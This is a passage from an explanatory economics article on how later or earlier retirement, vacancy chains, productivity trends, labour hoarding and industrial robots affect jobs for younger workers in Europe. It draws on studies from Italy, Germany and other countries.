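She also found that hiring fell most where suitable outside candidates were scarce. A firm that expects a long and expensive search for a successor can avoid it by keeping the older worker, so some of the lost hires would have been difficult to make anyway. Promotions fell most among middle-aged women in the older worker's occupation, while colleagues in other occupations could benefit if the older worker had firm-specific knowledge.

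Starting in 1994, Portugal gradually raised women's pension age from 62 to 65, the same as men's. According to *Increasing the legal retirement age*, firms employing older women then hired significantly fewer people, especially younger women. Dutch firms delayed hiring and hired fewer people overall after the Netherlands began raising its public pension age in the early 2010s. *Increasing the retirement age* (Sturm, 2025) likewise found significantly fewer new hires and slightly fewer pay rises for existing staff.

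Delayed retirements can also hold back young people who already have jobs. In *Career Spillovers in Internal Labor Markets* (2021), Bianchi, Bovini and colleagues compared Italian firms whose older staff had their retirement delayed by different lengths of time after the 2011 reform. When the average retirement age of workers close to retirement rose by a year, younger colleagues' wage growth fell by 2.5% a year, according to NBER's *Wage and Promotion Impacts of Older Workers Delaying Retirement* (2021). This happened only in firms with few opportunities for promotion. Without new teams to lead, younger staff in a firm that isn't growing have to wait for somebody to leave before they can be promoted.

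### When workers leave early

All of these reforms kept people in work, and their effects may not simply reverse when a wave of workers retires. From July 2014, Germans who had paid pension contributions for 45 years could retire at 63 on a full pension, up to 29 months earlier than before. Klemm (2025), in *Early Retirement, Capital Adjustment, and Technology Adoption*, followed 654 firms from 2010 to 2018 to see what happened when these workers suddenly left.

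Total employment at the firms drifted down and did not recover. Under the lump-of-labour assumption, they would have replaced the workers who left early and returned to their previous size. Hiring seemed to rise, though the estimate is imprecise, but more of the remaining staff also left. The firms did not replace the lost workers with machines either. Where an additional 1% of the workforce could leave early, the value of buildings and equipment was about 0.8% lower by 2016, and the decline was concentrated in firms with fewer than 60 employees. Klemm's explanation is that experienced workers leave with knowledge their successors need. Some firms bought more parts and services from outside suppliers instead.

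| Study | Reform | Firms and years | Effect on other workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeri and colleagues | Italy, 2011: retirement up to six years later | About 80,000 firms with more than 15 staff, 2011–12 | 0.7 fewer aged 30–55 and 0.2 fewer under 30 per delayed retirement |
| Carta and colleagues | The same | 1,025 firms with at least 50 staff, 2010–14 | About 0.5 more aged 15–34 per additional older worker |
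| Badalyan | Germany: at least three years later for women born from 1952 | About 160,000 workplaces, 2012–17 | 0.63 fewer outside hires and 0.46 fewer promotions per woman who stayed |
| Klemm | Germany, 2014: up to 29 months earlier | 654 firms, 2010–18 | Somewhat more hiring, but a slow fall in total employment |

Even the German estimate of 0.63 hires per retirement is well below one. Firms also replace only some of the workers they lose for other reasons. Badalyan cites studies in which employers made about 0.4 additional hires after a worker died suddenly and 0.3 to 0.35 when a woman went on maternity leave.

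### From the firm to the whole economy

When a firm hires fewer young people, those it turns away may find jobs at other firms. Suppose that 100 firms have to keep older workers and 100 similar firms do not, and that each would normally hire ten young people a year. The affected firms now hire eight each. If everyone they turn away finds a job at one of the other firms, those firms hire twelve each. A researcher who compares the two groups sees a difference of four hires per firm, even though the total number of young people hired is still 2,000.

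The same caution applies to an estimate by Boeri and colleagues that the Italian reform destroyed roughly 50,000 jobs. They multiplied the effect per delayed worker by the number of such workers, which leaves out any hiring the reform made possible elsewhere. Older people who stay in work spend more than they would if they were retired on a pension, and they pay contributions instead of drawing benefits.

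How far other firms make up for the lost hires depends on whether they are hiring. Bertoni and Brunello compared Italian provinces instead of firms, so their figures include young people who found work with another employer in the same province. Boeri and colleagues report that Bertoni and Brunello still found a loss of youth employment, and Carta and colleagues add that the loss was confined to economic downturns.

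The number of posts can change over a longer period. An employer with 4,000 posts whose staff all stay for 40 years needs 100 recruits a year. If they stay for 43 years, it needs only 93, and it would have to grow to 4,300 posts to need 100 again. One employer may be unable to grow that much. But a country whose people all work three years longer has more workers, more income and more spending, and the evidence from the twelve countries suggests that the number of jobs eventually grows too. Until it does, people looking for their first job can struggle to find one.

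### Following one vacancy

A retirement rarely leads straight to a job for a beginner, because few employers would give a 20-year-old the post of someone with forty years' experience. For example, if a maintenance supervisor retires from a German packaging plant, the plant might promote a 50-year-old technician and replace her with a 35-year-old machine operator from a nearby furniture factory. The furniture factory would then have a vacancy.

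| What the furniture factory does | Jobs in Germany | Young people hired |
|---|---|---|
| Hires a 20-year-old who has just finished an apprenticeship | Unchanged | 1 |
| Hires an unemployed machine operator of 52 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Buys a machine that does the operator's work | One fewer | 0 |
| Moves the work to its plant in Romania | One fewer | 0 |
| Cuts the post because orders are down | One fewer | 0 |

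In all five cases, the packaging plant had one retirement, one promotion and one outside hire, so a study of the plant would record a full replacement each time. But whether a young person gets a job depends only on the last vacancy in the chain. That vacancy is also for a different kind of work. The supervisor's retirement created an opening for a machine operator, so a forecast that counts retiring supervisors gives little indication of what school-leavers should train for.

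The same reasoning works for many retirements at once. Suppose that whenever a post falls vacant, there is a 50% chance that the employer fills it with someone who already has a job, which opens another vacancy. There is a 20% chance that a young person entering work gets it, a 10% chance that another person without a job does, and a 20% chance that the employer does not refill it. After 800 retirements, the vacancies are filled as follows:

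| | Vacant posts | Filled by people with a job | Filled by young entrants | Filled by others without a job | Not refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees' own posts | 800 | 400 | 160 | 80 | 160 |
| Second link | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Third link | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| All later links | 200 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 1,600 | 800 | 320 | 160 | 320 |

The 800 retirements lead to 1,600 vacant posts but only 320 jobs for young entrants. Employers can therefore be busy recruiting during a retirement wave while most young jobseekers notice little change.

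In a formula, where each chance applies to a single vacancy:

young entrants per retirement = chance that a young entrant fills it / (1 − chance that someone with a job fills it)

Here that is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. Suppose demand weakens and employers leave 35% of all vacancies unfilled, fill 10% with young entrants and fill 5% with other people without a job. The same 800 retirements then lead to 160 jobs for young people, half as many as before.

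## Productivity and the number of workers Europe needs

In that example, employers never refilled some of the vacant posts. A popular explanation for the absence of labour shortages is that this happened all over Europe, because better machines, software and organisation let each worker produce more. If that were the main reason, Europeans should be working fewer hours in total than before, and productivity should have grown faster as retirements mounted.

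European Commission data in CEIC's *European Union Annual Hours Worked* show that total hours worked in the EU rose by 15% between 1995 and 2025, from 308 billion to about 354 billion a year. Output per hour rose by 1.1% a year up to 2024, according to OECD figures, and by about 39% over the thirty years. Total output therefore grew by about 60% (1.15 × 1.39 = 1.60).

Productivity gains since 1995 saved a lot of work. Without them, the EU would have needed 493 billion hours of work to produce its 2025 output. But output grew faster than productivity, so people in the EU still worked 47 billion more hours in 2025 than in 1995.

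### Slower productivity growth during the retirement wave

The timing doesn't fit the explanation either. The table gives average growth per year.

| | Output | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 1999–2008 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| EU, 2010–19 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Euro area, 2019–26 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The productivity figures in the first two rows come from Eurostat's *Productivity trends using key national accounts indicators* (2024). The figures for hours combine its data on employment and working time with population growth of about 0.3% and 0.15% a year. These rows leave out 2009, when output per hour fell by 1.2%. Including that year would lower the average for the 2010s to about 0.8%.

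The last row is based on de Vries and McKeogh (2026), in *Q1 2026*, who compare the first quarters of 2019 and 2026. They exclude Irish industries dominated by foreign multinationals, whose accounts can distort output figures for the whole euro area. For the entire EU, including Ireland and the fast-growing eastern members, Eurostat and OECD figures imply that productivity grew about 0.6% a year from 2020 to 2025, still well below the earlier rates.

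Additional hours worked accounted for about a third of output growth in the first period and about 70% in the last. ESM (2025), a study by the euro area's rescue fund, likewise describes employment growth as the main driver of output. So as the retirement wave grew, Europe's output growth depended more on additional work and less on productivity.

In Germany, productivity also grew much more slowly than the 1.7% a year per worker that Prognos had assumed. The Dutch bank ING's *Eurozone potential growth could fall below 1% over the next few years* (2026) puts average growth in German output per hour at 0.5% a year over ten years. If output had grown by the forecast 1.6% a year while productivity grew that slowly, employers would have needed about 9% more workers after eight years, or roughly four million. They did not need that many because output also grew far more slowly than forecast. Weak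 productivity growth itself slows output by making a country's goods less competitive and holding down incomes.

Ageing is unlikely to be the main cause of the productivity slowdown, because it affected rich countries with very different populations. In the median OECD country, output per hour grew by 2.0% a year in 2001–07, 1.0% in 2008–19 and 0.8% in 2020–24. Economists have blamed slower diffusion of new technology, fewer new firms displacing old ones and a shortage of major inventions, but they have not settled the question.

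### Why employers kept staff in 2022–24

Productivity was especially weak after 2021. Euro-area employment grew by 3.3% between the end of 2021 and mid-2024, while output grew by only 2.4%, according to *Explaining the resilience of the euro area labour market between 2022 and 2024* (Berson, Botelho and colleagues, 2024). By the third quarter of 2024, nearly 600,000 more people were in work than the usual relationship between output and employment would imply.

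The ECB's economists give four reasons. Profit margins had risen, so firms could afford to keep people when business was slow. Prices rose faster than pay, which made labour cheap compared with energy and materials. The labour force was growing, and firms that had struggled to recruit, or expected to, hired people while they could. Finally, workers averaged five fewer hours per quarter than before the pandemic. According to Arce and Sondermann's *Low for long?* (2024), this was equivalent to losing about two million full-time workers, and firms probably hired some people to compensate.

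Labour hoarding means keeping staff a firm does not currently need. A firm whose 100 workers make 1,000 machines a year produces 10 machines per worker. If orders fall to 950 and the firm keeps everyone, output per worker drops to 9.5. When orders return to 1,000, productivity recovers, but the firm does not need to hire anyone. Hoarding therefore protects people who already have jobs and can leave fewer openings for beginners in the recovery.

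The ECB measures labour hoarding as the share of firms that have not cut staff even though their business has worsened. This share averaged 13% before the pandemic, reached almost 30% in the third quarter of 2022 and was down to 17% three years later, according to *Holding on* (Bodnár, Botelho and colleagues, 2025).

Most of this rise came from more firms having a bad year, not from employers becoming much more reluctant to let people go. In Berson and colleagues' slightly earlier figures, hoarding peaked at 27.4% of firms, when 78% of those in difficulty kept their staff, so about 35% of all firms must have been in difficulty. By mid-2024, 73% of firms in difficulty were keeping their staff, the same share as before the pandemic. If that share had applied in 2022, hoarding would still have peaked at about 26%.

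The effect of profits on labour hoarding also appears small. Arce and Sondermann cite an estimate that a firm with a profit margin one percentage point higher is 0.2 percentage points more likely to hoard labour.

The European Commission's *Persistent labour market tightness during a slowdown* (2023) finds that reports of labour shortages increased most between 2019 and 2023 in countries where the working-age population was ageing fastest. The Commission suggests that firms expecting many retirements had begun to recruit early. If so, the retirement wave raised demand for workers before it reduced supply, and temporarily lowered productivity because new recruits worked alongside the people they would replace. But the correlation between countries could have other causes.

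Arce and Sondermann expected productivity to recover as profits fell and wages caught up with prices, and it has recovered a little. Growth in EU output per hour rose from 0.2% in 2024 to 1.4% in 2025, with Ireland growing fastest, according to OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026). It was 0.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus labour productivity rises as EU growth accelerates* (2026). Excluding the Irish multinationals, euro area output per hour has risen by only about 1% in total since the start of 2023. Labour hoarding explains a dip, but productivity growth was already slow before firms began to hoard.

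### When higher productivity cuts jobs and when it adds them

Higher productivity reduces the work needed to make each product, but it also makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it. Whether an industry loses jobs depends on how much more they buy.

Suppose 100 people make 10,000 washing machines a year. The machines sell for €500 each, and for simplicity all the revenue goes to the workers, who earn €50,000 each. New equipment then doubles output per worker, and competition halves the price.

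| | Machines sold | Spending on machines | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 at €500 | €5.0 million | 100 |
| After, if demand responds weakly | 14,000 at €250 | €3.5 million | 70 |
| After, if demand responds strongly | 30,000 at €250 | €7.5 million | 150 |

Sales have to double for all 100 workers to keep their jobs, which means customers must spend as much on washing machines as before. This is likely when a product is new and many households cannot yet afford it. Once nearly every household has one, lower prices add few sales, and further productivity gains cut jobs.

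In the weak case, customers also have €1.5 million left over. If they spend it on home care, where a job also costs €50,000 a year, they create 30 jobs there, and total employment is still 100. Total employment may not stay at 100 if customers save the money or buy imports, or if the manufacturer keeps part of the gain as profit. A 58-year-old machine builder also may not want to become a carer. But if the 30 surplus workers are about to retire, the factory can shrink without dismissing anyone, while young people find work in home care.

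In 19 euro countries, manufacturing employment fell from 24.5 million in 1995 to 21.4 million in 2023, according to the statistical database DBnomics. Employment in services rose from 87.3 million in 1995 to 126.0 million in 2022. The popular explanation is therefore partly right about factories, many of which did not replace everyone who retired. Imports also reduced manufacturing employment, and some of the decline is only a change in how jobs are classified. When a car maker hires an outside firm to run its canteen, the cooks are counted in services instead of manufacturing, though they do the same work.

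Since the pandemic, the contrast between factories and public services has been in productivity as well as jobs. Berson and colleagues' figures cover the euro area from late 2019 to mid-2024:

| | Output | Workers | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about +6% | little change | +6% |
| Public sector, including education and health | +2.3% | +8.9% | −6% |

Average hours in the public sector fell by 2.0%, so total hours rose by about 6.7% and output per hour fell by about 4%. Manufacturing made all of its productivity gains before 2022 and lost some of them when energy prices jumped. Both figures should be treated with caution, because Irish multinationals inflate manufacturing output and statisticians have trouble measuring what hospitals and schools produce. If a care home hires more staff to give each resident more attention, its measured productivity can fall even though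 care has improved.

When workers move from factories to care, average productivity growth slows even if growth within each industry is unchanged. Suppose output per worker grows by 3% a year in factories and not at all in care. The average is 1.5% if each produces half of all output, but 0.6% if factories produce a fifth and care the rest. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol. ING's *The reasons behind Europe's productivity problem, and how to solve it* (2026) finds that employment in the euro area has shifted towards public administration, education and health since 2014–19. An older population needs more care, so ageing is likely to reinforce this shift. A retirement wave can therefore slow productivity growth while making it more necessary.

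### Offsetting a smaller workforce up to 2050

The number of potential workers in the euro area will peak in 2029 and be 6% lower by 2050, according to Oxford Economics' *Little respite for Europe's ageing labour market* (2025). If 94 workers have to produce what 100 did, each must produce 6.4% more (100 / 94 = 1.064), or about 0.3% more a year over 21 years.

If output per worker grew by 0.3% a year, total output would only stay the same. For total output to grow as fast as it would with a constant workforce, productivity would have to grow 0.3 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would.

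| Growth in output per worker, per year | Total output in 2050 compared with 2029 |
|---|---|
| 0.16%, as in the euro area from 2019 to 2026 | 3% lower |
| 0.3% | Unchanged |
| 1.0% | 16% higher |

An increase of 0.3% a year is small by past standards and looks large only because productivity growth has become so slow. If average hours per worker in the EU also kept falling by 0.2% to 0.3% a year, as they did between 1999 and 2019, output per hour would have to rise by 0.5% to 0.6% a year just to keep total output constant.

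The size of the fall in workers is also uncertain. In the European Commission's 2023 projection, the EU's labour force aged 20 to 64 shrinks from 201 million in 2030 to 184 million in 2050, or by about 0.4% a year. The projection holds participation constant within each population group, an assumption that made earlier forecasts too pessimistic. Oxford Economics raised its own long-run employment forecast by 1.2% in a single year, after more immigration and later retirement than it had expected.

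As Dräger showed for Germany, if the population shrinks along with the workforce, less productivity growth is needed to maintain output per person than to maintain total output. The table assumes that the number of workers falls by 6% in every case.

| Fall in population | Rise in output per worker needed to keep total output level | Rise needed to keep output per person level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 6.4% |
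| 3% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 6% | 6.4% | None |

Europe is closer to the first row, because most retirees live about another 20 years. Income per person is a better guide to living standards than total output, but total output matters more for government debt, which does not shrink when the population does.

Several estimates suggest that AI could provide about the 0.3% a year needed. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026) cites Bergaud's estimate of 0.29% a year for the euro area, and ING cites one of up to 0.3 percentage points for Europe. Other estimates vary much more widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimates 0.12 points a year for the United States, and the OECD estimates 0.2 to 1.3 points for the G7 countries. In 2023, Goldman Sachs projected about 1.5 points.

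Most of these estimates cover only about ten years. A boost of 0.29% a year for a decade would add roughly 3%, less than half of the 6.4% needed by 2050. But many of the estimates are based on what AI could do between 2023 and 2025, and it has become far more capable since. Lane notes that the gains would be much larger if AI also speeds up research, and much smaller if tasks that are hard to automate slow down the rest.

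A survey of 12,000 firms in the EU found that adopting AI raised productivity by 4% in the short run, without reducing employment. If every employer gained as much, that would cover more than half of the 6.4%. But early adopters may be the firms with the most to gain from AI, and some of their growth may come from taking customers from competitors.

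## Ageing, robots and the jobs of younger workers

Employers who cannot find workers may buy machines instead, so a retirement wave could speed up automation. The machines could do work that would otherwise have gone undone, but they might also do work that young people wanted.

Most of the evidence concerns industrial robots. In the statistics, a machine counts as a robot only if it works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting or assembly, which excludes conveyor belts. In 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and South Korea had 19.7, while the United States, which was ageing more slowly, had 8.4. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) argue that ageing explains much of this difference.

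### How a scarcity of younger workers can lead to robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide an industry's work into production tasks, such as welding, and support tasks, such as sales and office work. Production takes strength and dexterity, and American census data show that people over about 50 or 55 are much less likely to do it. The model simplifies this by giving all production tasks to people up to 55 and all support tasks to older people. The first group, which they call "middle-aged", starts at 21, so robots in the model also compete with young workers.

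A firm automates a production task when a robot does it more cheaply:

automate if wage / output per worker > cost of robot / output of robot

Suppose a welder costs €45,000 a year and finishes 9,000 parts, or €5.00 a part. A robot costs €54,000 a year and finishes 10,000 parts, or €5.40 a part, so the firm keeps the welder. As the population ages, factories compete for fewer people under 56, and a welder's pay rises to €50,000. The welder now costs €5.56 a part, so the firm buys the robot.

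When welders are expensive, engineering companies also profit more from inventing better robots, so they develop more of them. Both effects should be strongest in industries that employ many people under 56 and whose tasks are easy to automate.

In this theory, firms start to automate well before the large cohorts retire. Automation depends on the ratio of people over 55 to those aged 21 to 55, which starts to rise when the large cohorts turn 56. Germany's baby boomers reached that age between 2010 and 2025, about ten years before most of them could expect to draw a pension.

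### More robots where populations age faster

To test the theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. For example, if a town goes from 300 older and 600 younger people to 360 and 540, its ratio rises from 50% to 67%, so it has aged by 17 percentage points. They measured the change from 1990 to 2025, using forecasts for the later years, because a robot lasts about 12 years and its buyer has to think ahead.

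| Robots per thousand industrial workers | 1993 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 countries ageing faster | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 countries ageing more slowly | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| All 60 countries | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Countries with ten percentage points more ageing added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers over the period, when the average increase was about three. Differences in ageing alone account for 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. The ageing ratio was expected to rise by 51 percentage points in Germany and 28 in the United States, a gap large enough to explain about half the difference in robot adoption between the two.

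Robots could also cause a country to age, if they destroyed factory jobs and young people emigrated as a result. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption could not have influenced. They then used only this predicted ageing, and the estimate was slightly higher than before.

Firms automate in response to the age mix of the population rather than its size. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for ageing, they found no link between population growth and robot adoption. A workforce that shrinks at the same rate at all ages would therefore give firms no special reason to automate, even though a forecaster would predict a shortage.

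### Other differences between ageing countries

Germany, Japan and South Korea have old populations, but they also have strong engineering industries and large car makers. Those industries could explain why the three countries use so many robots, even if ageing had no effect.

Acemoglu and Restrepo try to rule this out by adjusting for income, schooling, the size of manufacturing and the initial number of robots. They also adjust for union bargaining, employment protection and labour taxes, which are themselves associated with more robots, presumably because they make workers more expensive. The link with ageing remains after all these adjustments.

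Acemoglu and Restrepo also compared each country with itself, testing whether it bought more robots in whichever period it aged faster, 1993–2005 or 2005–14. A lasting tradition of engineering should raise purchases in both periods, so it would not explain a difference between them. Countries did buy more robots when they aged faster, though the estimates are less precise and some are not statistically significant.

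Faster-ageing countries import more automatic welding machines and computer-controlled machine tools, relative to their other equipment imports, but not more computers, farm machinery or vending machines. If these countries were just keener on technology in general, they should also import more of some of those. Ageing also adds more robots in industries with fewer older workers. A ten-point increase in ageing adds 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, where most workers are under 56, but only 0.05 in textiles, where more are older.

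Together, these checks make it hard to attribute the link entirely to other factors. But the data cover only 60 countries, 31 of them in the OECD, and end in 2014.

Evidence from individual firms is less favourable to the theory. The German firms Klemm studied did not replace their early retirees with machines. However, they had little time to prepare, and the theory is about people under 56 becoming scarcer over decades, so both findings can be right. Klemm's result still makes it unlikely that employers typically automate in response to individual retirements.

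### Productivity and labour's share of income

In the theory, ageing could raise or lower overall productivity. An ageing country has fewer workers in their most productive years, which lowers output per worker, but it also has more robots, which raise it. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that ten points of ageing lowered output per worker by 1.9% between 1995 and 2007, but the margin of error is so wide that the true effect could easily be zero or positive.

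The prediction is clearer when industries are compared, because only some can replace scarce workers with robots. A ten-point increase in ageing raised output per worker by about 16% more in industries where robots can do many of the tasks than in industries where they can do few.

Workers' share of income should also be smaller in the industries that are easiest to automate. For example, a factory might earn €10 million after paying its suppliers and employ 120 people at €50,000 each. Wages are then €6 million, or 60% of its income. If robots replace 20 people while output and the remaining workers' pay stay the same, wages fall to €5 million, or 50%, and the owners' share rises from 40% to 50%. Output per worker rises from about €83,000 to €100,000.

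The evidence for this is mixed. Labour's share fell in ageing countries, and it fell further in the industries that the Boston Consulting Group had listed as most suitable for robots, such as cars and electronics. But when Acemoglu and Restrepo ranked industries by how many working hours go into tasks robots can do, the estimated difference was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

### Who lost factory jobs in Germany

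Germany has the most robots per worker in Europe and keeps detailed social security records, which makes it a good place to study which workers automation harms. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014.

They had no count of the robots in each district, so they calculated how many it would have if every industry used robots at the national rate:

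predicted robots per worker = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per worker in that industry)

If 20% of a district's jobs are in car making, which added 100 robots per thousand workers, and the other 80% are in industries that added one per thousand, the district's predicted increase is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1 = 20.8 robots per thousand workers. The average district's predicted increase was 4.6.

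German car makers might have bought robots because business was good, and a boom would also have affected jobs. Dauth and colleagues therefore used only the part of the increase in German robots that matched robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries.

Total employment hardly changed. Each robot removed about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, while about two jobs appeared elsewhere in the local economy. The records also show where people employed in 2014 had been in 1994. The table gives the effect of one more robot per thousand workers as a percentage of each sector's 1994 employment.

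| Position in 1994 of people employed in 2014 | Manufacturing | Other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the same plant | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| In another plant in the same sector | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Not yet in the labour market | −0.25 | +0.57 |
| In another sector or region, or without a job | −0.14 | +0.24 |
| Total | −0.47 | +0.72 |

People who already worked in manufacturing bore only about a sixth of the loss, because more of them stayed in their original plant. Newcomers to the labour market bore just over half, because fewer jobs opened up for them. When a robot takes over a machine operator's task and the operator moves to a new one in the same plant, no vacancy arises, so there is no chain of job moves that might have left an opening for an apprentice.

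"Newcomers" covers everyone who started work between 1995 and 2014, so the oldest were around 40 by 2014. Under the more cautious of two methods for calculating the margin of error, neither the total loss in manufacturing nor the total gain elsewhere is statistically significant.

These effects are small for the country as a whole. Germany had an average of 4.6 robots per thousand workers and the equivalent of 23.9 million full-time jobs, which implies about 110,000 robots. At 1.7 jobs each, they would have removed some 190,000 manufacturing jobs in twenty years, about a sixth of the 1.1 million that disappeared. If half of that loss fell on people entering the workforce, they missed out on roughly 5,000 factory jobs a year, in a country where several hundred thousand people start work each year. This estimate is rough, because comparing districts cannot capture effects that all of them share.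 But even if the true figure is twice as high, robots cannot have been a main cause of youth unemployment in Germany, or of the forecast labour shortage failing to appear.

### What happened to apprentices and machine operators

The service sector hired more young people than manufacturing turned away. Most of the extra jobs were in services to other businesses, which include software but also cleaning and security. Some may be former factory jobs that manufacturers now contract out. So the figures don't show whether a young person who wasn't hired at the car plant ended up with a better or worse job.

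Young people also changed what they studied. In a district with the average increase in robots, the share of workers under 30 with a degree rose by about half a percentage point more than it would have without robots, and the share with an apprenticeship rose by about 0.4 points less. This shift complicates the forecast by Prognos that most of the German shortage would be among people with vocational training. Robots reduced the need for some of those workers, but they also seem to have discouraged young people from training for the same jobs.

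For people already in manufacturing, the effect of robots depended on their occupation. Dauth and colleagues followed about 720,000 workers, aged 22 to 44 in 1994, for twenty years. Those in industries with many new robots spent 171 more days with their original employer than those in industries with few. Most of those extra days were in a different occupation. Their total earnings were about €3,400 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Machine operators did much worse, losing the equivalent of about 41% of one year's pay.

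Strong protection for existing staff may make it harder for people starting work. Huetsch found this in the United States, where automation since 1980 has harmed young workers more in places where unions were strong. Dismissing staff there is costly for unionised firms, so they shrink by hiring fewer people.

The German estimates suggest the opposite. In regions with above-average union membership, existing workers were more likely to keep their jobs, and newcomers also lost fewer. For each additional robot per thousand workers, newcomers lost 0.13% of manufacturing jobs there, compared with 0.42% elsewhere. Works councils, the elected staff bodies that negotiate with German managers, may have helped both groups. But these estimates have wide margins of error, and regions with strong unions differ in other ways.

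### Age groups in other European countries

Germany could be unusual, and studies covering more countries have produced different results. In *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes*, Albinowski and Lewandowski (2022) used employers' records on 21 million workers in 14 countries from 2010 to 2018. They tested whether an age group's share of employment in an industry changed more where robots spread faster.

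Robots reduced the shares of men aged 20 to 49, especially in routine manual jobs, but did not affect men aged 50 and over. This fits the German pattern of firms protecting their established staff. However, UNTANGLED, the EU-funded project that supported the research, reports that men aged 20 to 29 found work in other occupations, so their overall employment did not fall. The lasting loss was among men aged 30 to 49.

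Computers, software and telecommunications equipment had a larger effect than robots, and a different one. Young and middle-aged women gained from them, while women of 60 and over lost out, particularly in office and professional jobs. This is probably because fewer of the older women had the computer skills these jobs had come to require. Governments that want people to work longer so have some reason to worry about this kind of technology, which affects far more workplaces than robots do.

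Both sets of results concern shares. If an industry hires many women in their thirties, the share of young men falls even if none of them loses a job.

*The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues, 2022) examines movements into and out of work. It uses surveys from 16 countries between 2000 and 2017 that asked people about their employment status at the time and a year earlier. Workers in occupations with more robots were less likely to become unemployed. Bachmann and colleagues estimate that the spread of robots raised employment by 1 to 2% of the working-age population between 2004 and 2017, mainly because fewer people lost their jobs.

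Except in the countries with the highest labour costs, robots made young people less likely to lose a job and more likely to find one. They had the opposite effect on older workers. This is nearly the reverse of the German result. The benefit was greatest in countries with medium labour costs, such as Slovenia and Portugal. It was weaker in Poland, Slovakia and Hungary, where Bachmann and colleagues suspect that a lack of skilled workers kept firms from making full use of their robots.

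| Study | Coverage | Younger workers | Older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dauth and colleagues | Germany, 1994–2014 | Fewer factory jobs for newcomers, more service jobs | More likely to stay in their plant |
| Albinowski and Lewandowski | 14 countries, 2010–18 | Smaller share of routine manual jobs for men under 50 | Men of 50 and over unaffected |
| Bachmann and colleagues | 16 countries, 2000–17 | Fewer job losses and more hiring, except where labour costs most | More job losses and less hiring |

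Labour costs account for part of the disagreement. A robot costs about the same everywhere, so replacing a worker with one saves more in Germany than in Portugal. In countries with lower wages, firms may buy robots mainly to expand or to improve quality, and they then need more staff.

The rest probably comes from who is counted. Bachmann and colleagues left out people who moved between work and being outside the labour force, and they assigned unemployed people to an occupation by their last job. Their method therefore misses most school-leavers looking for a first job, the group that lost factory openings in Germany. Robots can make young workers' existing jobs safer while reducing openings for those who have yet to start work. In the version they published in 2024, robots have no overall effect on finding a job, and only the reduction in job losses remains.

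In the United States, by contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and pay most among people aged 35 to 54. American employers can dismiss staff more easily than most European employers can, which may be why established workers lost more.

### A few industries, and firms that grow

All of this evidence comes from a narrow part of the economy. Three quarters of the country and industry groups that Albinowski and Lewandowski studied had at most one robot for every 10,000 employees. German car making added more than 100 robots per thousand workers in twenty years, while some other industries added almost none. The German districts with the most robots are Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi have plants.

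Dauth and colleagues checked whether car making drives their results and found that robots in other industries removed manufacturing jobs at a similar rate. But the additional service jobs came mainly from robots in car making. Germany exports many cars, so when robots made them cheaper, manufacturers could sell many more and spend more on local services. A region whose factories make products with less potential for sales growth may lose factory jobs without gaining service jobs. The finding that robots left total employment unchanged is therefore less certain outside the car regions.

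Hospitals, care homes and building sites are among the employers that complain most about labour shortages, but they had hardly any robots in these years. Robots therefore did little to ease shortages or threaten jobs there.

Studies of firms also seem to contradict the claim that robots eliminate jobs. Dauth and colleagues cite research showing that Spanish manufacturers added jobs after buying robots. Bachmann and colleagues cite a study in which French manufacturers that automated lost fewer workers and hired more.

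If one of two factories with 100 workers each buys robots, cuts its prices and wins orders from the other, it might grow to 115 workers while its rival shrinks to 75. A study of only the first factory would suggest that robots created 15 jobs, even though the two factories together lost ten. Firms that expect to grow are also more likely to buy robots, so some of the 15 jobs might have appeared anyway.

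Comparing whole districts or industries avoids part of this problem, because it also counts the rival's losses. But the German estimates still miss some of the jobs lost by a rival in another district, and if the rival is in Italy, Germany gains at Italy's expense. The firm studies are still useful to a jobseeker, who is more likely to find an opening at a factory that has just bought robots than at a competitor that has not.

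### Empty posts or closed ones

None of these studies records whether a post was vacant before a robot took over the work, but pay trends provide indirect evidence. If robots did work that employers could not find people to do, pay for that work should have been rising beforehand. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing raises pay in manufacturing compared with other sectors, which suggests that some robots in fast-ageing countries filled labour shortages.

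The German evidence suggests that robots more often eliminated jobs that someone would have taken than jobs that employers could not fill. Employers who could not find the apprentices they wanted would have had to offer higher pay, but manufacturing pay rose, if anything, slightly less in the districts with more robots. Unemployment was also high for much of the period.

Young people's choices complicate this reading. Across Europe, more of them were going to university and fewer wanted factory work. If they avoided the same industries in Germany, Italy and Sweden, firms in all three countries may have bought robots because applicants were already becoming scarce. Dauth and colleagues' comparison with other countries cannot rule out a shared cause like this, because it removes only causes specific to Germany. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found that robots spread faster in OECD countries where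 education levels rose more.

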